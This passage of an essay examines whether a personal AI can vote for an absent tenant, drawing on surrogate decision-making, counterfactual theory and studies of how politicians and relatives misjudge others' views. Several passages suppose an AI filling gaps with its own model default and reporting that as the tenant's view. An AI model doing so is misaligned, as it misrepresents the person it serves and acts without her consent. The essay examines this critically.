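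Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the odds. Economists had reason to hope the result was a mistake, because their theories usually assume that the way a question is asked doesn't affect what people prefer. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections and designed their own experiments to deal with them, but the reversals still occurred. Other researchers finally eliminated them in artificial markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

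Something similar happens when people weigh money against a value they consider more important. In one study, some participants chose between two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life, and 67% chose that one. Other participants saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally good. Judging by those figures, only 4% would have preferred the programme that saved more lives.

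An AI could ask the tenant about cameras either way. If it asked "Do you want cameras in the hallway?", she might think mainly of safety and say yes. If it asked how much extra rent she would pay for them, she might name a figure so low that the AI would record her as opposed. Neither answer would be a mistake that the other corrects. Unlike the traders in those markets, she will vote on cameras once and get no feedback that would teach her to be consistent.

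Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the third umpire comes closest to describing preferences, at least for options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. He and two colleagues had argued that anyone who asks the public to value something like clean air should act more like an architect, helping people build a value they can defend, than like an archaeologist digging one up. People have to take part in that process. An AI that works alone from the tenant's record can also build a preference, but the tenant would have no part in building it.

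### Having a view and being ready to form one

A person can hold a view while not thinking about it. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute both while she watches a sparrow and when her mind is on other things. In a 1994 article, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished these stored beliefs from a disposition to believe, which is a readiness to form a belief when the matter comes up. The tenant has probably never considered whether a hallway camera would film her coming home at five in the morning. She would agree at once if asked, but on Audi's account she would be forming that belief then, not reporting one she already had.

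Audi drew this distinction for beliefs, but it is just as useful for opinions on policy. If the tenant would come out against cameras however anyone raised the subject, her AI can be right or wrong about what she would say, even though she has no opinion yet. It could truthfully say that she would oppose cameras, but not that she opposes them, because she has not formed that view.

Her reaction may not be that firm. Perhaps she would say yes if a neighbour began with last month's burglary, and no if he began with who keeps the footage. Then there is a fact about what she would say in each conversation, but possibly none about what she would say if somebody simply asked.

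Philosophers have long disagreed about how to treat such sentences. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, "If somebody had asked her, she would have said no" is true if she says no in the possible situation most like the real one except that somebody asks her. The theory selects a single such situation, so as long as she answers yes or no in it, either "she would have said yes" or "she would have said no" must be true.

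David Lewis, in his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, denied that there is always a single closest situation. In a well-known example, the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi are imagined as compatriots. Bizet might have been Italian or Verdi might have been French, and nothing seems to favour either possibility. Lewis held that in such a tie both "would" statements are false, and we can say only what might have been the case. If the conversation about the burglary and the one about the footage are equally close to what really happened, then it is false that the tenant would have said yes and also false that she would have said no.

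Stalnaker replied that when two situations tie, it is unsettled which one the sentence is about. It is then true that she would have given one answer or the other, but neither is definitely the one she would have given.

The two philosophers' views have similar practical consequences for the AI at the meeting. If her vote differs across the closest situations, neither view allows the AI to say flatly that she would have voted no. Both allow a statement about odds, such as that she would say no in most of the conversations she might plausibly have had. Zaller and Feldman's theory would also allow little more than that.

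### Which version of her should count?

Even a statement about odds depends on which version of the tenant the AI imagines: tired after a shift or rested, aware or unaware of who will keep the footage. Medicine has faced this problem for decades, because someone has to decide for patients who are unconscious or too confused to decide for themselves. Under the rule of substituted judgment, a surrogate, often a relative, should decide as the patient would have if competent, meaning able to understand and make the decision.

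The rule comes from nineteenth-century cases about money. When someone had lost the capacity to make decisions, and so was a "lunatic" in the language of the law, English courts could distribute their property only for their own benefit. In *Clarifying substituted judgement*, Phillips and Wendler describe *Ex Parte Whitbread* (1815), in which this principle was an obstacle to helping close relatives in need. The courts avoided this restriction by considering what the owner would have wanted done with the money.

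*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) calls substituted judgment a legal fiction and describes two ways in which courts used it. On one reading, they had to establish what this particular person would have done, which took real evidence. On the other, they only had to decide what any reasonable lunatic would have done, so a judge who found a relative's request reasonable needed little else. Courts later extended the rule to people who had never been competent, for whom there could be no evidence of what they would have done. American courts took up the rule for medical treatment in the 1970s. In one of the best-known cases, the court described its task as making the decision Joseph Saikewicz would have made if competent, although he had been severely disabled all his life.

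The looser reading let a judge do what seemed sensible and attribute the decision to someone who could not object. An AI would do much the same if it filled the gaps in the tenant's record with its model default and reported the result as her view.

Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007), in *What the patient would have decided*, argue that the usual rule, that a surrogate should decide as the patient would have, is too incomplete to guide anyone. It does not specify how competent the imagined patient is, or what else to assume about their outlook and circumstances. Broström's thesis mentions that the surrogate could imagine the patient as they were when last competent, at their most capable, acting in character, or deciding under better conditions than they ever had. These versions of the patient could decide differently.

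The tenant's AI faces the same choice, because the instruction "vote as she would have voted" is consistent with three different outcomes. She might have voted for cameras if asked last week, after a neighbour's flat was burgled. She might have left the decision to the others if asked in her usual frame of mind. She might have voted against cameras if she had known that a security firm would keep the footage for a year.

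Some critics also object that imagining the patient competent changes the case too much. A patient whom a stroke has left unable to decide would, if competent, presumably not have had the stroke, and so would not need the treatment. The tenant's AI could make a similar mistake. If it imagines her at the meeting, it may imagine a woman who has her evenings free. But she misses the meeting because she works nights, which is also why she walks through an empty hallway at five in the morning.

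Some philosophers have tried to repair the rule by specifying more carefully which possible situation the surrogate should consider. Johansson and Broström (2011), in *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making*, accept that this may deal with the objection, but think the attempts so far have misunderstood the rule's moral purpose. Their complaint seems right. No theory of conditionals can settle whether the AI should imagine the tenant before or after she learns about the footage, because that depends on why anyone wants to know what she would have said.

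Broström thinks the imagined patient should be well informed about the facts, have time to think and be free from undue pressure, which makes them somewhat better placed than most real patients. This is attractive because hardly anyone wants a surrogate to copy their misunderstandings. But he accepts the awkward consequence that studies comparing surrogates' guesses with patients' own answers would not measure whether surrogates meet the standard, because those answers come from people as they are. Likewise, if the tenant came home and said that she would have voted yes, her AI's developer could always reply that a better-informed tenant would have voted no.

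Phillips and Wendler think a surrogate should choose whatever best promotes the life the patient valued, rather than try to predict her decision. Asking "What would she have decided?" is, in their view, a rule of thumb that usually leads to that choice but fails when people make choices they themselves regret. In their example, an unconscious patient who always refused injections now needs antibiotics through a drip. If she refused because her religion taught that needles violate something sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. But if she refused because of a fear she thought baseless and could never overcome, her past refusals are no reason to withhold the drug.

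On this approach, the AI would need to know what the tenant thinks of her own reactions. If she feels uneasy whenever a stranger is on the stairs but considers the feeling silly, it should count for little in favour of cameras. Phillips and Wendler also accept that several options often fit the life a person values, and that in such cases there may be no correct choice for the surrogate. The camera vote looks like such a case, since the tenant's record fits either answer.

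Other writers would change the aim more. Daniel Brudney wants the surrogate to continue the life the patient led. This is a milder demand, which the patient's or family's interests can more easily outweigh. Phillips and Wendler object with the case of a man who repeatedly ignored his family's interests under the stress of medical decisions and always apologised later. A surrogate who continued the life he led would ignore his family's interests again. Daniel Sulmasy and Lois Snyder tell surrogates to pursue the patient's good in the light of the patient's values, which moves the surrogate from delegate towards trustee in the political theorists' terms.

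Broström also suggests that the rule may be there to show the patient respect rather than to serve the patient's interests. Imagining what the patient would have chosen means taking seriously a point of view other than one's own. On this view, a surrogate who tries honestly and gets it wrong has done no harm. This is a humane way to treat a grieving daughter's mistake, but it is hard to apply to software. It is unclear whether a language model can respect anyone, and a tenant who comes home to a camera outside her door has good reason to care whether the model guessed her view correctly.

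### Calculating an informed opinion

Political scientists have used statistics to estimate what people would think if they knew more. In 1996, Larry Bartels did this for American presidential elections, and Scott Althaus later did the same for policy opinions. They start with a survey that records people's opinions, demographic details and political knowledge. Bartels measured knowledge using interviewers' ratings of how well informed each person seemed, while Althaus used scores on factual questions.

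The next step is a regression, a formula fitted to the data, that predicts opinion from knowledge, from demographics and from the two multiplied together. For one demographic fact it would look like this:

support = a + bK + cD + d(K × D)

K is knowledge, on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is 1 for people in some group and 0 for everyone else. Fitting estimates a, b, c and d. The last term matters because knowledge may shift the answers of people inside and outside the group in different directions. Real studies include many demographic facts and use a version of the formula that keeps predictions between 0% and 100%. The researcher then sets K to its maximum for everybody, keeps their demographics the same, and calculates the new predictions.

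Some invented numbers show how this would work for cameras. Let D stand for working nights, and suppose the fitted formula is

support = 0.70 − 0.10K + 0.05D − 0.30(K × D)

Predicted support among night workers falls from 67% for those who know little about the subject (K = 0.2) to 35% for those with K = 1. Among day workers it falls only from 68% to 60%. An AI guided by the informed prediction would therefore vote no for the tenant and yes for the neighbour who works days, whereas one guided by the prediction at their present level of knowledge would vote yes for both.

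Bartels analysed the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. On average, a voter's probability of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the probability he calculated for a fully informed voter with the same characteristics. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democratic candidates almost two points better, than they would have done among fully informed voters. This partial cancelling helps a pollster who wants the national result, but it doesn't help an AI that represents one tenant, because an opposite error about somebody else doesn't correct an error about her.

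The main objection to the method is that knowledge isn't randomly assigned. Night workers who have read up on cameras may differ from other night workers in ways that the survey did not record. Perhaps more of them distrust their landlords and read up on cameras for that reason. The regression's estimate of the effect of knowledge would then include a difference caused by distrust, and teaching the tenant the same facts might not change her answer at all. Controlling for age, income and education helps only to the extent that those details capture the other differences between well-informed people and everyone else. The surveys also measure general political knowledge, which is different from knowing who will keep this footage.

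Even without these problems, the result would be the average opinion of well-informed people who resemble her on paper, which is a refined base rate like the Brazilian predictions.

James Fishkin's deliberative polls survey the same people before and after they learn more about an issue, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring participants together, usually for a weekend, and give them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with a moderator, question experts and politicians, and then answer the survey again. At the first deliberative poll, in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

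The participants at a deliberative poll think the matter over, and their new opinions are their own. It is harder to say whether the facts changed their minds, because they also met strangers, listened to arguments and knew that people were watching. The main difficulty in the tenant's case is that the poll shows her opinion only if she takes part, and then the AI no longer needs to guess. If she doesn't take part, the poll shows other people's new opinions, which they formed partly because of conversations she never had.

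The most ambitious proposal of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed that people should give a future AI far more capable than themselves the goal of acting on what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI should act only where the wishes of these improved people agree, and should extrapolate those wishes as we would want it to.

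He illustrates the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Someone who wants the diamond asks for box A, not knowing that it is in box B. Handing over box B gives them what they wanted, though not what they asked for. Few people would object to that much extrapolation. An AI voting on behalf of a tenant who wanted protection from burglars would be doing the same if it knew the cameras were dummies and voted against paying for them.

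Cases with more steps are harder, and Yudkowsky had terms for what can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability in the extrapolation, as when small differences in what the tenant hears first lead her to opposite conclusions. "Muddle" is conflict among her own wishes. "Distance" is how far the result lies from anything she would now accept or understand. For example, an AI might work out that a wiser tenant, after years of reflection, would welcome cameras, but the tenant it represents could find the reasoning baffling and a vote for them outrageous.

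Nobody knows how to carry out the full procedure, and Yudkowsky meant it for humanity as a whole rather than for one person's vote. It is still useful as the far end of a scale that begins with the tenant as she was last week. As the AI moves along this scale, it removes more of her mistakes, but its conclusion becomes harder to check against anything she has said or would say now.

### What predicted agreement is worth

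Even if none of these difficulties arose, and the AI knew for certain that the tenant, properly informed, would have voted no, that would still not amount to her consent. Ronald Dworkin explained why in 1973, when discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, which rests on the principles that people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one.

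Dworkin's example was the sale of a painting. On Monday he does not know what it is worth and would have accepted an offer of $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that he would have agreed on Monday. Even if he would have agreed, he didn't, and only an actual agreement would have bound him. Dworkin allowed that an imaginary agreement can still be useful because it may draw attention to some other reason for thinking an arrangement fair, but that reason has to justify the arrangement without relying on the imaginary agreement.

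Broström and Johansson (2007), in *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, make a similar argument against substituted judgment, which most of its defenders say protects the patient's right to self-determination. They ask whether the usual reasons for letting people make their own choices still apply when the choice is imaginary. One reason is that people often enjoy deciding for themselves, but an unconscious patient can't enjoy a decision. Another is that children learn to decide by being given choices, whereas the patient learns nothing when a surrogate decides. Broström and Johansson conclude that supporters of the usual defence still need to give an argument for it, though they do not claim to have refuted it.

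Much of this carries over to the tenant. A vote she doesn't know about gives her no satisfaction and no practice at making up her mind, and her neighbours can hardly hold her responsible for it. The reason that comes closest to applying to a predicted vote is that people tend to be good judges of their own interests. If she is the best judge of whether a camera outside her door would bother her, an accurate prediction of her judgment gives the meeting some of that knowledge. But the prediction is evidence about what would be good for her, and other evidence could outweigh it, whereas her actual vote would count whether or not it was good for her.

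The AI's position is also weaker than the surrogate's because the tenant is at work and can be asked by phone. A surrogate has to imagine the patient's answer because the patient cannot give one.

A careful AI could still tell the meeting that she opposed inspections inside the flats and asked for a better lock. With better evidence than her present record provides, it could add that she would probably vote no if she knew how long the firm would keep the footage. That wording makes clear that the claim is a prediction and that it assumes she knows about the footage. A ballot has no space for such qualifications. If the AI votes anyway, its right to do so has to come from permission she actually gave.

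## How well do human representatives guess other people's views?

Politicians guess what their voters want, and relatives guess what patients who cannot speak would want. Researchers have checked thousands of these guesses against what the voters and patients said themselves. The results give the tenant a standard for judging her AI, since a person could represent her instead. If a neighbour holding her proxy would misjudge her a third of the time, an AI that did the same would be no worse at guessing, though it might have other faults.

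### Two paths from opinion to a vote

In 1963 the political scientists Warren Miller and Donald Stokes published a study of how voters' opinions influence the votes of members of Congress. *Inaccurate Politicians*, by Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues, takes from it two main ways this can happen. Voters can elect someone who shares their views and then votes by conviction, or the representative can work out what voters want and vote for that.

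A representative who votes by conviction, much like Mansbridge's gyroscopic representative, doesn't need to know what voters think, provided the voters chose well. One who follows the voters has to judge their views correctly and then act on that judgment. Politicians do seem to act on it, since Walgrave and colleagues point to studies of the American Congress, the French National Assembly and New Mexico's legislature in which politicians' beliefs about public opinion affected their votes. The more likely failure is therefore misjudging the voters, and a politician who conscientiously follows a mistaken belief about them will move policy away from what they want.

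The tenant did not choose her AI for its opinions, so only the second path is open to it.

### What American politicians thought their districts wanted

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, surveyed 3,765 sitting American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. They asked what percentage of people in the politicians' districts would agree with statements on nine issues, including gun control, abortion and same-sex marriage. Most of the issues were prominent and opinion on them had been fairly stable, so the researchers expected the politicians to do well.

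To check the answers, the researchers needed the real percentages, but nobody polls every state legislative district. In a 2017 manuscript of the paper, they describe two ways to estimate the percentages. For the main survey, in 2014, both methods use a national poll in which 56,200 people answered questions with nearly the same wording.

The simpler method pairs each person in the poll with the politician from the same district. It takes the politician's guess p, as a share between 0 and 1, and subtracts the person's answer o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The overestimate of support is then

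average of (p − o)

If a politician guesses 80% and only 60% of residents agree, the differences average 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. The poll may include only a few people from a single district, but this matters little because the method needs a reliable average only across all districts together. The researchers also weighted the data so that the people polled resembled the population and each politician counted equally.

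The other method, multilevel regression and poststratification, estimates opinion in each district separately. It fits a model that predicts people's answers from their age, race, education, gender and district, then uses census counts to weight the predictions by how many people of each kind live there. For example, if the model predicted 70% support among two-fifths of a district's residents and 50% among the rest, the estimate for the district would be 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58%. The two methods rest on different assumptions but gave very similar results. The figures below come from the simpler method.

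| Proposal | Actual support | Politicians' average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Universal healthcare (2012) | 57% | 43% |
| Always allow abortion as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Same-sex marriage (2014) | 57% | 50% |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants with jobs and no felonies | 46% | 37% |
| Let police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |
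| Let employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
| Abolish all federal welfare programmes (2012) | 9% | 32% |

Politicians overestimated how conservative their districts were on all nine issues. The healthcare and welfare figures are the least reliable, because the public answered those questions two to four years before the politicians did, and the healthcare question was worded differently for the two groups. But differences in wording cannot explain the 36-point error on background checks.

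Politicians of both parties made these errors, and Republicans made larger ones. Where residents split evenly on same-sex marriage, the average Republican politician thought they opposed it by nearly three to one. In the few districts where both candidates replied, Broockman and Skovron found that the candidates' guesses about the same residents differed in the same partisan way, so at least one of them had to be wrong, regardless of the poll's accuracy.

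Yet the politicians' guesses did track differences in opinion between districts. They could tell a liberal district from a conservative one but placed both too far to the right. An AI could make the same kind of mistake about people. It might rank forty tenants perfectly from most supportive of cameras to most opposed, but place them all a little too close to "no" and so vote wrongly for those only slightly in favor. A developer who reported only the accuracy of the ranking would miss this error.

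Broockman and Skovron suspected that the people who contacted politicians were unrepresentative of their constituents. Miller and Stokes had already observed that a representative knows constituents "mostly from dealing with people who do write letters". In a 2008 survey, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the House. The gap was 41% when the member was a Republican and about 9% when the member was a Democrat. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as the general public to contact officials, and gun owners who belonged to the National Rifle Association were nearly four times as likely, which fits the very large error on background checks. Most of the politicians had taken no opinion polls, which might have corrected their impressions, but those who took more polls were not significantly more accurate.

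### Hardly better than the voters themselves

Walgrave and colleagues tested how well politicians guess other people's views. In 2018 and 2019 they interviewed 866 politicians face to face in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. The politicians used a slider from 0% to 100% to estimate support for eight or nine current proposals, and the researchers polled the public on the same proposals at about the same time. They then compared the politicians' accuracy with that of random guessing and of ordinary citizens who had done the same task.

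Random guessing is a more forgiving standard than it sounds. If t% of the public supports a proposal, someone who picks any number from 0 to 100 with equal chance will miss by an average of

(t² + (100 − t)²) / 200

points. That is 25 points when opinion splits evenly and 41 when 90% of people are on one side. For the proposals in this study it came to about 29 to 32 points, depending on the country. The politicians missed by 17.6 points on average, so they clearly knew something. But the citizens missed by 20.9, and nobody's career depends on how well a citizen reads the public.

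The politicians also put the majority on the wrong side 29% of the time, or on 2.3 of eight proposals on average. Random guessing would get four wrong on average, and citizens got 2.7 wrong. About one politician in five did no better than random guessing. At least 60% of people with an opinion were on the same side in 70% of the mistakes, so close splits in opinion don't explain most of them. These figures are for estimates of the general public's views, which the Swiss politicians did not have to make, but politicians were about equally inaccurate about their own party's voters.

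Ministers and party leaders in the same interviews were hardly more accurate than backbenchers, and the politicians whom colleagues named as especially good judges of the public were no better than the others. People can evidently gain a reputation for understanding others easily without understanding them. Similarly, a fluent AI that talks as if it knew the tenant well may still guess the tenant's views badly.

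The conservative lean appeared in these countries too. Averaged over the proposals, about 81% of the politicians overestimated how conservative voters were, though Canadian and German politicians underestimated it on immigration. Unequal contact is a hard way to explain the lean here, because people with conservative opinions were not consistently more likely to contact a politician. Dias, Lucas and Sheffer (2026) argue in *Beyond the mean* that the lean has appeared under too many different political systems for any straightforward explanation of that kind to work. Unequal contact may still explain part of the American error, which was particularly large on guns.

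### Guessing from one's own opinion

Another source of error is projection, the tendency to guess other people's views from one's own, which psychologists have known about since the 1920s. Sevenans, Walgrave and colleagues (2023), in *Projection in Politicians’ Perceptions of Public Opinion*, looked for it in the same four-country interviews, which had also recorded the politicians' own opinions. They compared politicians who were judging the same voters on the same issue, so real differences in voters' opinions could not explain the result. Politicians who totally agreed with a proposal put support among their party's voters about 24 points higher than colleagues who totally disagreed. For the general public, the gap was about half as large.

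The researchers' count of guesses about party voters shows why it would be a mistake for politicians to stop projecting. Here "agreed" means that the politician was on the same side as most of the party's voters.

| | Politician assumed agreement | Politician assumed disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They did agree | 3,940 right | 691 wrong | 4,631 |
| They did not agree | 996 wrong | 617 right | 1,613 |
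| Total | 4,936 | 1,308 | 6,244 |
| Share wrong | 20% | 53% | 27% |

Politicians were wrong 20% of the time when they projected, assuming that their voters shared their views, and 53% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss, when they decided that their voters disagreed with them. If they had projected on every question, they would have been wrong only in the 1,613 cases of real disagreement. That is 26% of the total, slightly less than the 27% they got wrong using their judgment.

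The arithmetic behind this is simple. A politician who projects is right whenever the voters happen to agree, and in this sample they agreed 74% of the time. To improve on projecting, politicians need evidence of disagreement strong enough to outweigh those odds. They did have some evidence. They assumed disagreement in 38% of the cases where it existed and in only 15% of the cases where it didn't, so their suspicion was about 2.6 times as likely when it was correct. But real disagreement was only about 0.35 times as common as agreement, and

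0.35 × 2.6 ≈ 0.9

Even when a politician suspected disagreement, it was slightly more likely to be absent than present. For acting on the suspicion to be worthwhile, politicians would have had to be nearly three times as likely to suspect disagreement when it existed as when it didn't.

Projection can still lead to mistakes. Politicians were more than three times as likely to misjudge the majority view among their party's voters when they disagreed with it. In the table, they misjudged it in 15% of cases when they agreed with it and 62% when they disagreed. A statistical model that allows for how evenly the voters were split, and for differences between politicians and between issues, puts these figures at 14% and 48%. The figures also differ because the table leaves out undecided politicians and guesses of exactly 50%, which the model counts as correct.

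Representation depends on an accurate guess only when the politician and the voters disagree. If both want stricter gun laws, a politician who votes by conviction gives the voters what they want, even without knowing what the majority thinks. If they disagree, a politician who wants to follow the voters has to know their view. Miller and Stokes's second path, through the politician's perception of voters' views, therefore seems to matter only when the first, through the politician's own views, fails. Projection makes the second path fail at the same time, since a politician who disagrees with the voters will usually believe that they share the politician's opinion. Sevenans and colleagues add that this leaves voters to secure representation themselves, by electing people who agree with them on everything.

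The politicians were right about their party's voters 73% of the time overall, but only 38% of the time when they disagreed with those voters. The overall figure is much higher because it consists mostly of cases in which the politicians and voters agreed.

Some of this apparent projection may be sound reasoning. People tend to vote for a party whose positions they like, so a politician who knows nothing else about the party's voters has good reason to expect them to share those positions. Some politicians may also meet mostly like-minded people, or may have adjusted their own opinions to match what they believed voters wanted. The interviews cannot separate these explanations. Sevenans and colleagues doubt that adjustment explains much, since it is hard to see why politicians would keep adjusting to a majority that doesn't exist.

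A politician's own view may be a good clue to what voters think because the voters chose the politician. A language model that drifts towards its default is doing something like projecting, but the tenant did not pick the model because she agreed with it, so there is less reason to treat its default as a guide to her views. The default may still match what most tenants think, in which case the AI will be right about most of them. It will be wrong about the tenants who hold a different view, and an accurate guess would have made a difference for them.

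### Why the errors lean one way

Projection alone can't explain the conservative lean, since left-wing politicians who projected should have thought the public was further left than it is. Dias and colleagues studied this lean among 1,865 town and city politicians in Canada, who placed their average resident on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) between 2020 and 2023. The researchers estimated residents' real positions from 94,073 survey responses and census data. The politicians placed residents more than half a point too far to the right, which is about the size of the ideological gap between Canadian men and women. About 30% of the politicians put their residents on the wrong side of the middle.

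In 2024 the researchers asked 788 politicians to lay out twenty tokens along the scale, each standing for 5% of residents. The same politicians also placed the average resident directly, and the order of the two tasks was random. Their direct estimates were 0.67 points too far to the right, while the average of the tokens was off by only 0.19. Most of the improvement seems to have come from thinking harder, because politicians who laid out the tokens first also made better direct estimates afterwards. The rest probably came from being able to show that residents' views varied.

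The order in which the politicians laid the tokens shows two separate errors. They began with residents close to their own position, as projection would predict, but this effect had nearly gone by the last few tokens. They also placed too many of the later tokens on the right, whatever their own politics. Left-wing politicians therefore began much too far to the left, drifted to the right and ended with an average that was quite accurate. For right-wing politicians, both errors pushed the estimates to the right. The researchers had predicted that conservative residents would come to everyone's mind first, and they still don't know why politicians add so many at the end.

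The left-wing politicians were accurate because two mistakes cancelled out. An AI could likewise vote correctly for the tenant on cameras if it overestimated her fear of burglars but its default leaned towards privacy by about as much. Nobody could detect either mistake from that one vote, and on the next question both might push the AI's answer in the same direction.

### What happens when somebody corrects them

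*Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate* (Pereira 2021) used six surveys of Swedish members of parliament between 1985 and 2006 to look for causes of error in their beliefs about voters' views, then used an experiment in Switzerland to test what would reduce such errors. Over 90% of the Swedish parliament took part in each survey. Members correctly named the majority view among their own party's voters 73% of the time. In a statistical model, the probability of being right was 90% for members who agreed with those voters and 52% for members who did not.

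When white-collar voters disagreed with the majority of the party's voters, members were 12 points less likely to identify the majority view correctly, and they tended to report the white-collar view instead. Disagreement by less privileged voters had no such effect. The error was about 18 points among members who never met blue-collar trade unions and about 12 among those who met them once or twice a month.

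For the experiment, Pereira asked 2,917 Swiss local officials to predict how their own municipality would vote in two national referendums two weeks later. One would have put the Swiss constitution above international treaties, and the other would have subsidised farmers who let their cows keep their horns. Unusually, Pereira could check each prediction against real vote counts instead of relying on a poll.

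One group of officials only made predictions. A second group first had to guess the make-up of the local electorate, such as the share of people who were born abroad or supported a particular party. They then saw the official figures and had to take them into account when predicting. A third group did the same and also read a warning that "people tend to project their own preferences to others", with advice to allow for it.

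In the treaty referendum, officials who saw the figures were 6.4 points more likely to predict the local majority correctly. On the cow question, the gain was about three points, too small to distinguish from chance. Officials who also read the warning projected their own views less, but they were no more accurate than those who saw only the figures.

Pereira's likely explanation is that projecting usually gave the officials the right answer, because about two-thirds of them agreed with their local majority. Suppose an official who always projects agrees with the majority on 67 questions out of 100. If a warning makes her switch one guess in ten at random, she will spoil about seven right answers and correct about three wrong ones. Officials learned from the warning that they might be wrong, but not on which questions. The experiment doesn't isolate the warning's effect, because everyone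 who read it had also seen the figures, and Pereira thinks the combined task may have been too demanding.

Developers might give an AI representative a similar warning by instructing it not to impose its own opinions on the tenant. Even if the instruction made the model rely less on its default, it would give the model no new information about her. The Swiss result suggests that facts about the people being represented are more useful than a warning, though the officials received facts about groups of voters, and representing the tenant requires facts about her.

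Better information can also change what politicians do. Broockman and Skovron cite field experiments, including one that Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran among New Mexico legislators, in which a few dozen calls from constituents or a single poll of their opinions changed how legislators voted. This suggests that at least some legislators had been willing to follow their voters but hadn't known what those voters wanted. But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered American state legislators data on their constituents' opinions, most never opened it. Pereira calls their findings less optimistic than his own.

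An AI has no crowded diary and will process whatever record someone gives it. For the tenant, the shortage is in the record itself.

### Relatives who speak for patients

The task of a relative who decides for an unconscious patient is closer to the AI's, because the relative speaks for one person and has usually known that person for years. To test how well relatives apply substituted judgment, researchers study patients who can still answer. They describe a hypothetical illness, ask the patient which treatment they would want, and ask the relative to predict the answer.

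*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than others, and neither were those who had talked with the patient about treatment beforehand. A general chat with the tenant may therefore not fix her AI's guesses.

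Whether 68% accuracy is good depends on how often patients make the same choice. If 70% of patients would refuse a treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would do better than the relatives did. If patients split evenly, that guess would be right only half the time, and 68% would show that relatives knew something about the individual patient. The studies covered 151 scenarios, so the overall figure mixes easy predictions with hard ones and doesn't show how much the relatives' personal knowledge contributed.

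More recent estimates are no more optimistic. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, put surrogates' error rate for end-of-life decisions at a third or more. They also cite a study in which surrogates correctly identified patients' wishes about taking part in research only a little over half the time. One possible reason is that families discuss research even less often than they discuss dying.

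Relatives also project their own wishes onto the person they speak for. Angela Fagerlin and colleagues reported in 2001 that surrogates' predictions were closer to what the surrogates wanted for themselves than to what the other person wanted. As with the politicians, projecting was still right more often than assuming a difference. A son who would want every possible treatment will usually be right about a mother who wants the same. If she would rather stop, he is likely to ask for treatment she would have refused, and he may sincerely believe he is following her wishes.

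Some of the surrogates' apparent errors may belong to the patients. Wilkinson and colleagues report the objection that people often cannot tell what they would decide until they are in the situation. A healthy person's answer about an imagined stroke is then an uncertain guide, even to that person's own later choice. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a patient has a settled view but gives an answer that reflects it only 80% of the time, and the relative also identifies the settled view 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, their answers will match when both are right or both are wrong:

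0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A relative could know a patient's real view fairly well and still score 68%. Nobody has shown that this happened in the 16 studies, and a patient may have no settled view to know. But this kind of test can't distinguish a relative's mistakes from day-to-day changes in the patient's own answers.

Ethicists have cited surrogates' record of guessing patients' choices as a reason to use software for the task. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's choice from the choices of thousands of people of similar age, sex and condition. Critics replied that it would ignore the patient's own values. They argued that a correct prediction is not enough, because respecting a patient means deciding for reasons that patient would accept. Later proposals would therefore add the patient's own writings and past statements, perhaps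 by training a language model on them. Wilkinson and colleagues take these proposals seriously but still consider the accuracy of such predictors an open question.

### One person is harder to guess than a crowd

Swedish members of parliament were right 73% of the time and patients' surrogates 68% of the time, but these similar numbers measure different abilities. The politicians were estimating a group's opinion, and even a perfect estimate of that gives only a base rate for any one member.

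A group's opinion is also steadier than a person's. Suppose each of 1,000 tenants would say yes to cameras on six days out of ten, depending on mood and on what they had just heard. A poll of all 1,000 would usually find between 57% and 63% in favour on any given day, even though any one tenant's answer would change from day to day. Politicians estimating a group's opinion therefore have an easier task than someone guessing one person's answer, yet their estimates are off by 17.6 points on average.

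In other ways, the personal AI has an easier job than a politician. It can keep everything the tenant has told it, and it can phone her to ask. A politician has thousands of voters, remembers the few who wrote in, and can't call every voter before every vote.

The medical studies are therefore the closer comparison, though still an imperfect one. Accepting a ventilator is a graver decision than putting a camera in a hallway, and a daughter's knowledge of her father differs from a record of three remarks to a piece of software. Still, politicians and relatives are both least reliable about people who disagree with them. A tester could check an AI for the same fault by scoring it separately on people whose answers differ from the model default. If most people agree with the default, a single average would mainly reflect how well the AI did for that majority.

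## How much do a few known answers reveal about the next one?

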